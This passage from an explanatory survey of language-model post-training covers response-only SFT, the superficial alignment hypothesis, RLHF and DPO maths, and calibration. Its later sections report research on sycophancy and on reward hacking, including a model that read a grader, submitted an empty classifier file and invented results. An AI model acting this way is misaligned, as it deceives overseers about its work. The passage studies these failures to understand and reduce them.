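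A second measurement helps to explain this. The researchers took pairs of requests and checked whether a model gave the right response to a request a higher probability than the response to the other request:

$$p(\text{right response}\mid\text{request})>p(\text{other response}\mid\text{request})$$

The base models could already match responses to requests about as well as the instruction-tuned ones. The base version of Llama-2-7B did so in 80.4% of cases and the tuned version in 77.4%. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. The base models didn't give the right response because they assigned a higher probability to other text, such as a further question, than to any good response. Training on responses makes good responses more likely in general, and the model's existing ability to match them to requests then makes the right one likely for each request.

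The next experiment used responses that were wrong for most requests. The researchers trained each model on a single task and then tested it on general instructions.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B wins | OLMo-7B wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| 374 short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 maths word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| 571 poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| 1,000 recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
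| 1,000 chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

(The paper's introduction gives 23.7% for poetry with Llama-2-7B, but its results table lists that figure for the maths problems.) Models trained only on poems or recipes gave fairly ordinary answers when asked how US states got their names. The model trained on maths often wrote a normal answer and then added four hash marks and a number, the way solutions end in its training data. It fully adopted the style of its training problems only when a request closely resembled them.

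The models trained on chess were an exception, because almost everything they wrote was another chess game. This may be because games begin with one of a handful of moves, and the models learned to give those moves very high probability. Narrow training therefore doesn't always lead to general instruction following, and even the best single-task models lost most of their comparisons with models trained on varied requests.

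For the last experiment, the researchers trained nothing. They wrote three rules that give each possible next token a score, and combined the scores with the base model's probabilities:

$$p_a(w\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(w\mid x)\,e^{r(w,x)}}{\sum_{v}p_{\text{base}}(v\mid x)\,e^{r(v,x)}}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $w$ is a possible next token, $r$ is the sum of its scores, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. Hewitt and colleagues describe the rules as follows:

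- The score of the end token rises steadily from 0 to 15 over the first 250 tokens of the response. After 50 tokens it is 3, which multiplies the end token's weight by about 20.
- Fifteen tokens get a fixed score throughout. The opening angle bracket, which is part of the template's markers, gets −4, which cuts its weight to about a fiftieth. Words such as "I" and "should" also become less likely.
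- Every token that the response has already used gets −1.5, which cuts its weight to less than a quarter.

With these rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of its comparisons, about as many as the best single-task version. The win rate fell to 10.4% without the rule about ending, 14.3% without the penalty on repetition and 16.3% without the fixed scores. The researchers tuned the rules by hand on a separate set of requests, and they say the answers aren't amazing. Still, none of the rules depends on what the user asked, so the base model must have supplied the connection between request and answer.

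The rule about fixed scores lowers the weight of "I" and similar words because the base model often used them to decline requests it could have answered, with phrases like "I don't know". But the rule applies whether or not the model knows the answer, so while it improves instruction following, it probably also suppresses honest admissions of ignorance.

An and colleagues independently trained newer base models on responses alone, using three collections of responses. Human evaluators found 84% of replies acceptable from the smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, and 90% from Gemma-2-9B. For Llama-3.1-8B, they also compared each reply with one from a model trained on requests paired with responses. They judged 72 to 82% of the comparisons a tie, depending on the training data, and preferred the model trained on pairs in most of the rest. That model's replies often had a more suitable format, so the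 requests in SFT data seem to help a model choose among the kinds of response it has learned.

An and colleagues also tested refusals. They mixed 100, 200 or 500 refusals, without the harmful requests that had prompted them, into 1,000 ordinary responses. Models trained on this mix refused harmful requests much more often than models trained without the refusals. They needed more examples than models trained on requests paired with responses, but their refusal rates came close. Both kinds of model wrongly refused harmless requests at similar rates.

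This result is striking, although the refusals in the training data hinted at the requests. Each refusal explained which safety policy the request would have violated, so a reply declining to help with fraud showed that the request involved fraud. The model still had to recognise new harmful requests and connect them with the right explanation, which it must have learned to do mostly in pretraining.

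An and colleagues found a similar result with prompting. When they removed the requests from a four-example version of URIAL and kept only the responses, two base models scored about as well as with the full prompt. Assistant dialogues in the pretraining data might explain some of these results in recent base models, but that is less likely for OLMo-7B, which Hewitt and colleagues used. Both studies tested mostly single requests, so they provide little evidence about whether a model keeps following an instruction throughout a long conversation.

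### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The claim behind much of this work is the superficial alignment hypothesis from *LIMA* (2023). It states that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training teaches it which formats to use with users. If this is right, a small set of examples should be enough for this later training. The researchers therefore collected 1,000 requests and responses, varying the requests but keeping the style of the responses consistent. Hewitt and colleagues later used the same collection in their experiments.

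The terms "knowledge", "capabilities" and "format" are vague, and critics have used that vagueness to challenge the superficial alignment hypothesis. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) write in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) took the hypothesis to mean that performance should level off after a few examples. Both found that many tasks need much more training before performance levels off, and concluded that the hypothesis is incomplete. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the difference between base models and assistants is stylistic, but argues that this may be less true of reasoning ability.

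Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace the vague terms with a measurement. They ask how long a computer program has to be to reach a given score on a task, if it can use the base model for free:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\{\operatorname{len}(P):\operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the target score, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $P_\theta$ is a program $P$ with access to them. Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once the model is available.

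Measuring program length in bits puts the earlier evidence on one scale, because a program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples, or additional model parameters. No method can calculate the shortest possible length in general, so the researchers tried many programs and recorded the best score at each length. The shortest program that reaches a given score may be shorter than the one they found.

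The programs were often tiny. On GSM8K, a test of primary-school maths problems, the tested base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the score of the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes, about the size of an ImageNet image, raised it to 78.4%. On IFEval, which tests instructions that software can check, such as length limits, models needed slightly more than 1.25 megabytes to reach their best scores, which is still minute compared with the terabytes of text used in pretraining.

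The researchers also compared base models with their post-trained versions. To reach its best score, the base version of Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 625 kilobytes for GSM8K and 3.1 megabytes for IFEval. After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference. For SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, the base version's GSM8K score levelled off only at about 6.2 gigabytes. On this account, post-training makes it easy to reach the high scores that pretraining made possible. Post-training also raised the best scores themselves, from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K for SmolLM3. But the developers of both models had included training examples for GSM8K and IFEval in post-training, which may explain part of the improvement.

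I think the new definition resolves much of the disagreement. A short program can be enough for a good score even if, as the critics found, the last few points take far more information. Vergara-Browne and colleagues could not improve much on 78.4% for Olmo 3 32B even with their longest programs. But they don't say how short the program must be or how high it must score for the hypothesis to hold, so it is hard to see what result would refute it.

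A short program may also be hard to find or have large effects. The measure excludes the data and computation needed to find the program, and a few hundred bytes might be enough to switch an important behaviour on or off. The main experiments covered maths, translation and instruction following, so they don't show whether a similarly short program could get a model to admit ignorance or refuse harmful requests.

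### Evidence that post-training changes more than style

Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, found several cases where instruction-tuned models did worse than their base models, which we would not expect if post-training only made existing abilities easier to use. On GSM8K without worked examples in the prompt, the base version of Llama 3 70B solved 90.8% of the problems, almost 33 percentage points more than the instruction-tuned version. For Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, the gap was about 31 points, but it shrank to about 2 points when the prompt contained eight worked examples.

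But the comparison was uneven. A model got credit for a problem if any of 20 attempts was right. For the instruction-tuned models, the researchers sampled these attempts at random in the usual way. For the base models, they started each attempt with a different likely first token and then always took the most likely continuation. This produces a variety of openings, which helps a base model when its usual opening doesn't lead to the solution, but a user who asks only once doesn't get that variety.

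Other results were mixed. On MedCalc, a test of medical calculations, the base version of Kimi K2 scored 76.2% and the instruction-tuned version 70.1%, but the tuned versions of Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V3.1 beat their base versions. On another maths test, Qwen3-14B's base version beat the tuned version by 10.8 points with one automatic grader but by only 0.8 with another. Munjal and colleagues also found that instruction tuning helped some small models a lot, raising Llama 3 3B from 29.0% to 67.2% on the same maths test. The study is good evidence that large base models already have much of the mathematical ability, but weaker evidence that instruction tuning damages it.

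*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, November 2026) provides more direct evidence. It compares what six models represent internally with what they answer, before and after post-training. Laubrock measured the internal representations by training probes, simple classifiers that try to read a property such as truth from a model's activations. He scored both probes and answers with d′, which measures how well they separate two classes. A score of 0 is chance, and a negative score means they tend to get the order the wrong way round.

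One task was to judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The probes separated true from false statements perfectly in every base model, but some of the models answered poorly. The base version of OLMo 2 7B scored 0.80, and that of Apertus 1.5 8B, a Swiss model, scored −0.88. After SFT, OLMo scored 3.36 and Apertus scored 4.54, the maximum for this test. The base models already had the information before SFT, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, but some of them didn't use it properly in their answers.

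Post-training made the answers worse on a different task, in which Laubrock asked the models whether a person or an AI had written German texts. Probes could again tell the texts apart well, but the models' answers were often near or below chance. Post-training lowered the answers' d′ by 0.34 on average. The average fell in all six model families, but the effect varied a lot with the model, the texts and the wording of the question.

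These changes affect whether an answer is right, so they are hard to describe as a matter of format. They also extended beyond the last layers, where we might expect a superficial change to be. When Laubrock combined the first eight layers of Apertus after SFT with the remaining 24 from the base model, the combined model lost the base model's modest ability to recognise AI-written textbook summaries. In OLMo 2, SFT changed how the middle layers represent a negated statement. Copying only the statement's activations from the SFT model into the base model at layer 12 produced 82% of the improvement. In three other models, the same kind of transfer produced at most 19 to 45%, depending on the model.

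The training data may explain why results on the two tasks moved in opposite directions. OLMo 2's SFT data contained 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true or false, but Laubrock found none that asked who or what had written a text. He then trained the base model on 20,000 of its usual SFT conversations, with or without 1,994 correctly labelled examples of human and AI news articles. With the examples, d′ rose from −0.06 to 2.18 on a separate set of newspaper texts and from −0.12 to 1.39 on textbook summaries. On short chat messages it fell from 0.04 to −0.58, probably because the features that distinguish AI-written news from human-written news don't distinguish chat messages in the same way.

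## Training on preferences and rewards

SFT trains a model only on responses that someone else has written, not on those the model would write itself. It therefore makes bad responses less likely only indirectly, by making the example responses more likely. It also cannot mark one bad response as worse than another.

Preference training and RL instead use judgments of responses a model has produced, and so select among the many things it can write. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) illustrate the need for this selection with a coding assistant, which should recognise common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but should write code like the rare good code in its training data. They add that people's judgments of which response is better are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

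### InstructGPT

Researchers had already used human feedback to train simulated robots and Atari players, and later to improve summaries. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to GPT-3 and to the broad mix of requests that OpenAI's customers sent. They hired about 40 contractors and trained InstructGPT in three steps:

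1. The contractors wrote good responses, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. The researchers trained a separate reward model to predict which response a contractor would prefer.
3. The fine-tuned model answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored its answers, and an RL algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the model to raise the scores.

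Ranking saves effort, since one ranking of nine responses contains 36 comparisons. The third step needs no human labels at all.

The contractors preferred responses from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time if GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. The version trained with SFT alone ranked between the prompted GPT-3 and the final model. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT added information not in the text in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

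Most of the people who judged these responses had also supplied training data, but a separate group of contractors who had supplied none preferred InstructGPT about as often. A more basic limit is that people disagree about which response is better. Two contractors chose the same response about 73% of the time. The reward model predicted a contractor's choice 72% of the time, about as well as another contractor would have.

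The contractors' instructions also changed. During training, the instructions put helpfulness first when it conflicted with safety, but in the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new last layer, which outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ for a response $y$ to a request $x$. Its loss on one comparison is

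$$L=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $y_w$ is the response the person preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two rewards into the probability that a person prefers $y_w$. If the reward model scores the preferred response one point higher, this probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores the preferred response one point lower, the loss is 1.31. Only differences count, so adding ten points to every response would change nothing.

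Like the pretraining loss, this loss does not measure whether text is true. If people prefer a fluent false answer to a clumsy true one, the reward model learns to score the false answer higher.

The RL step then looks for a model $\pi$ that earns high rewards without moving too far from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

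The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model among the kinds of response on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from settling on a single high-scoring answer. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The new probability of a response is its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, divided by a constant $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities add up to one.

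| Response | Starting probability | Reward | New probability, β = 1 | New probability, β = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

With β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the starting probabilities by these gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing each by their sum, 2.15, gives the fourth column. The best response, C, is still not the most likely one because its starting probability was so low. Halving β squares the multipliers, which raises C's probability to about two-thirds.

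Hewitt and colleagues' three hand-written rules had the same form, applied to one token at a time. No program can list every possible response, so training approximates the solution by sampling some responses and adjusting the model according to their scores.

### Where the score comes from

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, needs neither a separate reward model nor RL. Rearranging the solution above expresses the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities:

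$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a given request, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the language model itself:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_w)-s(y_l)]\big)$$

Here $s(y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio in the formula above. It is positive if training has made response $y$ more likely and negative if training has made it less likely.

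In direct preference optimization (DPO), people still make the judgments, but the model learns from a fixed set of response pairs and generates no text during training. This makes DPO much simpler and means it requires much less computation. But if the model develops a new fault partway through, no pair in the set will cover it.

In AI feedback, a language model replaces the human judge and compares responses using principles written by people, such as a description of what counts as harmful. Developers can collect far more comparisons this way, but any mistakes the model makes in interpreting the principles enter the training data.

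For mathematics and programming, a program can score each response by comparing the final answer with a known one or running a set of tests. A common algorithm for such rewards, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to the same problem and compares each score with the group's average. In a group of eight, a correct response gets a weight of about 2.5 if it is the only one, and about 0.35 if seven are correct. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

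Some aspects of assistant behaviour are easier to check automatically than others. For the summary prompt, a program can easily count the sentences, but checking whether they are faithful to the paragraph is harder. For the birthday prompt, a program can check the date, but if a wrong date and "I don't know" both score zero, guessing has a higher expected score than admitting uncertainty.

### How far reinforcement learning depends on the base model

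In the exact solution, a response that starts with zero probability stays at zero, however high its reward. In practice, a response with a very small starting probability has the same problem, because RL learns only from responses the model samples.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, calculated how many scored attempts training needs in a simplified model where each request has one correct response and training adjusts only the last layer. They studied policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, which make a sampled response more likely when it earns a high reward. The number of attempts grows roughly in proportion to $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the probability that the base model writes the correct response, so a success rate of one in a hundred is enough to start from.

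If the base model does hardly better than chance, the number of attempts needed to find a rewarded response can grow exponentially with the response's length. For example, if a response has 20 tokens with ten options each, there are $10^{20}$ possible responses, and only one earns a reward. In this theoretical model, scoring the response after every token avoids the exponential growth because the learner can find the right tokens one by one.

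In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in real networks. They rewarded models for producing a particular line from a film, with no credit for coming close. Qwen2-7B produced the line 3.5% of the time before RL and 99.9% afterwards. Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.5% to 10%. The larger Qwen3-8B never produced the line, before or after RL. When the researchers first used SFT to raise its starting rate to 43%, RL took it to 100%.

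They repeated the test with a problem from the 2025 AIME, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. An all-or-nothing reward raised the model's success rate from 3.9% to 10.2%. When a language model judged the answers and gave partial credit for five intermediate steps, the rate reached 92.2%, and some solutions combined steps differently from the reference solution. Clay and colleagues present this as evidence that RL can teach new behaviour if the reward is detailed enough. But the model had already solved the problem in 5 of 128 attempts before training. The researchers also trained and tested it on this one problem, with steps taken from a known solution, so the result doesn't show a general gain in mathematical skill.

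Many researchers think that RL mostly "sharpens" a model, making it reliable at what it could already do occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), an early statement of this view, reports that base models can already produce the solutions their RL-trained versions find, and that the range of solvable problems often narrows as training goes on. The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. RL-trained models typically do better on a single attempt, while base models catch up or overtake them when $k$ is large.

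Several 2026 results fit this view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school maths problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when sampled 64 times on each. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), RL raised Qwen3-14B's single-attempt success rate by 2.1 percentage points, while its pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The fall is weak evidence of lost ability, since those figures would fit a drop from 20 to 19 problems solved out of 30.

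Part of the gain on single attempts may come from learning to finish within the test's length limit rather than from new knowledge. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) therefore counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finished all eight of its attempts at a problem and got every one wrong. This criterion can still credit RL with too much, because a base model that solves a problem 5% of the time would fail all eight attempts about two-thirds of the time. Even so, gains that met the criterion were rare.

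The evidence on the other side mostly concerns longer or better-designed training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also reports a modest gain in reasoning itself after sustained training, alongside a much larger effect from formatting. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard RL stalls because every attempt fails on the problems that most need new methods, so the model receives no reward to learn from. It argues that a well-planned sequence of problems can overcome this. Most of the sharpening results come from models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they are a poor guide to what much larger training runs at leading companies can achieve.

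Results from training with random rewards also point to the base model's influence. When Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100 maths prompts with random rewards, its maths scores went up. With the same kind of training, an OLMo 3 model fell from 86% to about 32% on GSM8K, although its instruction-following score dropped by only about 2 points. Their explanation is that random rewards on a narrow set of prompts reinforce whatever the model already tends to write, which in Qwen's case was good mathematics. An improvement after RL therefore doesn't prove that the model learned from the reward.

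For instruction following, most of what users need may be for RL to sharpen abilities the model already has. For example, if a model keeps to a two-sentence limit in six tries out of ten, RL can make it do so nearly every time.

### Loss of variety

The same concentration is harmful when a task calls for variety. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked models to choose between options with stated probabilities, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. They made 200 separate calls for each of five such targets and measured the total-variation distance between the results and the target, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. For example, a model that always answers A has a distance of 0.3 from the 70/30 target.

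| Model family | Base model's average distance | Instruct model's average distance | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

Rounding explains why the gap for Mistral is not exactly 0.25. The base models were not good at this either, and on the 70/30 target Llama's instruct version did better than its base. But the average distance rose in all three families. In OLMo 2, it grew with every stage of training, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RL with checkable rewards.

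Preference training can't be the only cause, because SFT alone increased the distance in OLMo 2, and the Mistral model's developers describe its post-training as SFT without RL from human feedback. Extra training in general is not the cause either, because a version of Qwen2.5 with much more pretraining on code and no instruction tuning scored 0.168, slightly better than the ordinary base model.

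The instruct models could still describe the target distribution. When the target was a 70/30 split, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls, but when Jang and colleagues asked it to describe the distribution in a single reply, it gave 70% and 30%. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. This lack of variety hardly matters for a question with one right answer, but it does matter for brainstorming, or for researchers who use models to simulate survey respondents. When GPT-4o answered opinion questions in the role of a described person, it gave the same answer in all 50 calls for 57% of the combinations of person and question.

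### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Preference training can encourage it even if the judges are only slightly biased. Suppose that 62% of the time, judges choose a reply that agrees with the user over an equally good one that disagrees. The reward model then learns to score the agreeing reply about 0.5 higher. In the exact solution, the odds of the agreeing reply rise by a factor of $e^{0.5/\beta}$. This factor is 2.7 if β is 0.5, but if β is 0.1 it is about 148, which can make the agreeing reply nearly certain.

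Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for the parts of the network involved in sycophantic agreement. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct multiple-choice science questions that it could answer correctly, and added a sentence in which the user named a wrong answer. For about a third of the questions, at least one such sentence changed the model's answer.

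The researchers then examined the attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They replaced one head's output at a time with its output from a run without the user's opinion, and measured how far this moved the model back towards the right answer. Some heads in the earlier layers carried the user's opinion. Others in later layers retrieved the answer whether or not the user had given an opinion.

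Post-training strengthened the model's opinion heads but barely changed its answer-retrieval heads. The ten strongest opinion heads had an average effect of 0.051 in the base model and 0.116 in the instruct model, on a scale where 1 would mean complete recovery of the right answer. For the ten strongest answer-retrieval heads, the average went from 0.117 to 0.118. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads were the same in both versions.

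Post-training therefore amplified a mechanism that pretraining had already produced. It makes sense that pretraining would produce it, because an answer stated earlier in a document is usually good evidence of what comes later. The comparison covers one model's post-training as a whole, so it can't separate the effect of preference training from that of SFT. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), however, cites the sycophancy of recent OpenAI chat models as a case of training that exploited flaws in a learned reward.

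### Exploiting the score

A model exploits a reward, or "hacks" it, when it earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The exact solution shows how training can make a rare error more common. If the example above included a worthless fourth response that the model wrote once in a thousand attempts, and the reward model mistakenly gave it a reward of 4, its probability would rise to about 2.5% with β = 1 and about 26% with β = 0.5.

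Language models used as judges make such errors. Some accept a lone opening brace, or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, as the correct answer to a maths problem. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which flaw a model would exploit first. For each response pattern, they multiplied the rate at which the starting model produces it by the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts it. If the model writes a pattern in 2% of its responses and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, a training step with 256 responses rewards it about three times.

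The model exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main training runs. In all 12, the pattern with the highest product spread first, while the judge's most frequent error spread first in only six. Reward exploitation thus depends on the starting model in the same way as useful learning does. The small Qwen model in these experiments almost never produced such patterns by itself, so the researchers planted them in its SFT data. Without planting, they saw no exploitation within 300 steps.

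Models exploited the judges only on hard problems, where a false success is often the only success in its group, so GRPO gives it a large weight. A more accurate judge did not prevent this. The judge with 97.9% accuracy accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems, and models exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. A judge with 93.3% accuracy accepted the brace on only 13%, and models exploited it in one run out of three. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern with a fixed rule, and each time the model exploited a different pattern.

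Models that can use tools have more ways to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with shortcuts available. In a task that required training and evaluating a classifier, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that would check its submission, noticed that the program never opened the classifier file, and submitted an empty one along with invented results.

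DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to RL, took such shortcuts in 13.9% of its attempts, the highest rate of any model tested. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its pretraining but relied mainly on SFT afterwards, did so in 0.6%. This suggests that RL encourages shortcuts, but the two models differ in their entire post-training, so RL may not explain the whole gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took none, so a high rate is not inevitable for a capable assistant. But models with rates near zero cheated more on harder versions of the tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) similarly found that nearly every current coding model tested tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest tasks.

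In Thaman's experiments, simple improvements to the test environment, such as removing access to the grader's files, cut the rate of exploitation by almost 88% without reducing the number of tasks the models completed.

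## Calibrated probabilities without admitted ignorance

A reward that gives a wrong date the same score as "I don't know" encourages guessing, but base models make up facts even before any training with rewards. This seems odd because their probabilities are often well calibrated, meaning that answers given 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. A calibrated model's probabilities therefore give some indication of when it is likely to be wrong, but its answers rarely express that uncertainty.

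### A calibrated guess

Suppose a base model has to complete a text with Adam Kalai's birthday but has no information about it. If the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, it is perfectly calibrated, because each date is right about one time in 365. Its average loss is log 365, or about 5.90. If it instead put half of the probability on one arbitrary date and spread the rest evenly, its average loss would rise to about 6.57, so pretraining penalizes unfounded confidence.

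When the program samples a date, the output no longer shows the model's uncertainty. It might be "7 March", in the same form the model would use for a birthday it knows, but a date sampled this way is wrong 364 times out of 365. Greedy decoding doesn't help, since even the most likely date is almost certainly wrong. The model could state the probability in words, but that can sound unnatural, as in Kalai and colleagues' example, "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th".

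The model also gives some probability to "I don't know", but that probability reflects how often writers admit ignorance, not how likely the model is to answer correctly. A biographer who writes "was born on" nearly always goes on to give the date, and people who don't know a stranger's birthday seldom write about it. If, say, 2% of comparable texts continue with an admission of ignorance, a model that matches the corpus will produce one about 2% of the time and a date the other 98%, even if it has no information about which date is right.

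### Why the loss produces calibration

If a model is miscalibrated, a simple correction lowers its loss. Take a set $A$ of continuations to which the model gives a total probability of 70%, although they make up only 60% of the text. Multiply the probability of each by a factor $s$, then rescale everything so that the probabilities add up to one again. The loss changes by

$$\Delta L(s)=\log\big(1+(s-1)\,\hat p(A)\big)-p(A)\log s$$

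where $\hat p(A)$ is the model's probability for the set and $p(A)$ is its share of the text. At $s=1$, where nothing has changed yet, the slope of this function is $\hat p(A)-p(A)$, or 0.1 in the example. A slightly smaller $s$ therefore lowers the loss. The best value is about 0.64, which brings the set down to 60% and saves 0.023. Only when the two probabilities agree is there nothing to gain. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, give this derivation. Any model flexible enough to approximate such a rescaling should learn it in training.

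In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from the probabilities of particular texts to the meanings of answers. If a model is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident, making every wording of its most likely answer slightly less likely in those cases would lower its loss. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss.

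The rest of their explanation is a conjecture with partial proofs. It assumes that pretraining makes the improvements that are easy to learn. This improvement should be easy to learn if the model can predict, before it writes the first token, how likely it is to give each answer. It doesn't need to predict which answer is correct.

Image classifiers are sometimes badly overconfident, which seems to count against such a general argument. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference between classifiers and language models to when developers stop training. Developers of language models stop before the loss on held-out text rises, whereas developers of classifiers care about accuracy and often continue while that loss gets worse.

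### Grouping answers by meaning

A model asked for the capital of France can answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, so the probability of any one wording is a poor measure of the model's confidence in the answer. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore drew 50 responses to each question at temperature 1, with five worked examples in the prompt, and grouped the responses by meaning. For most maths responses, a program extracted the final answer. For the others, a second language model reduced each response to a short answer and grouped those that matched.

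The model's confidence is the share of responses in the largest group, and the model is counted as correct if that group's answer is right. For example, if 35 responses mean Paris, 10 mean Rome and 5 mean Berlin, the model is 70% confident in Paris. If the model is calibrated, its most common answer should be right for about 70% of the questions on which it is about 70% confident.

The researchers tested base and instruction-tuned models from Alibaba, Google, Mistral and Meta, with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. They used four sets of questions: GSM8K, the harder maths problems of OpenMathInstruct-2, TriviaQA, and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions its developers selected to be difficult for OpenAI's models. They ran more than 650 evaluations.

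Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word, a phrase or a single sentence. Size made no clear difference, and even models with under a billion parameters did well. (The instruction-tuned versions were often overconfident.)

Base models became underconfident on the maths problems when they wrote out their reasoning first. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 attempts gave a different one. This fits the conjecture, because a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. As a further check, the researchers trained small additions to Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's own answers from the question alone. The models for which these predictions were accurate were also better calibrated.

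The base models in these results were tested under favourable conditions, since the five examples in the prompt had already established what kind of document it was. Nakkiran and colleagues also expect exceptions for questions about common misconceptions. If 70% of the relevant texts say that bats are blind, a model can be 70% confident in the myth and wrong every time it gives that answer.

Calibration also does not guarantee that a model can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is 75% confident in every answer and right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not show which answers to withhold. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) illustrates this using simulated data that match one of Nakkiran and colleagues' calibration plots. The simulated model is wrong 25% of the time. To cut this to 5% by withholding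 its least confident answers, it would also have to withhold 52% of its correct ones.

### From recognising errors to making them

Hallucinations are plausible but false statements by language models. Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum hallucination rate from the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid.

Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of valid statements and $\mathcal E$ the set of plausible but false ones. The training text contains only valid statements. Each example in the classification task is equally likely to be a statement drawn from the training distribution and labelled valid, or one drawn uniformly at random from $\mathcal E$ and labelled an error.

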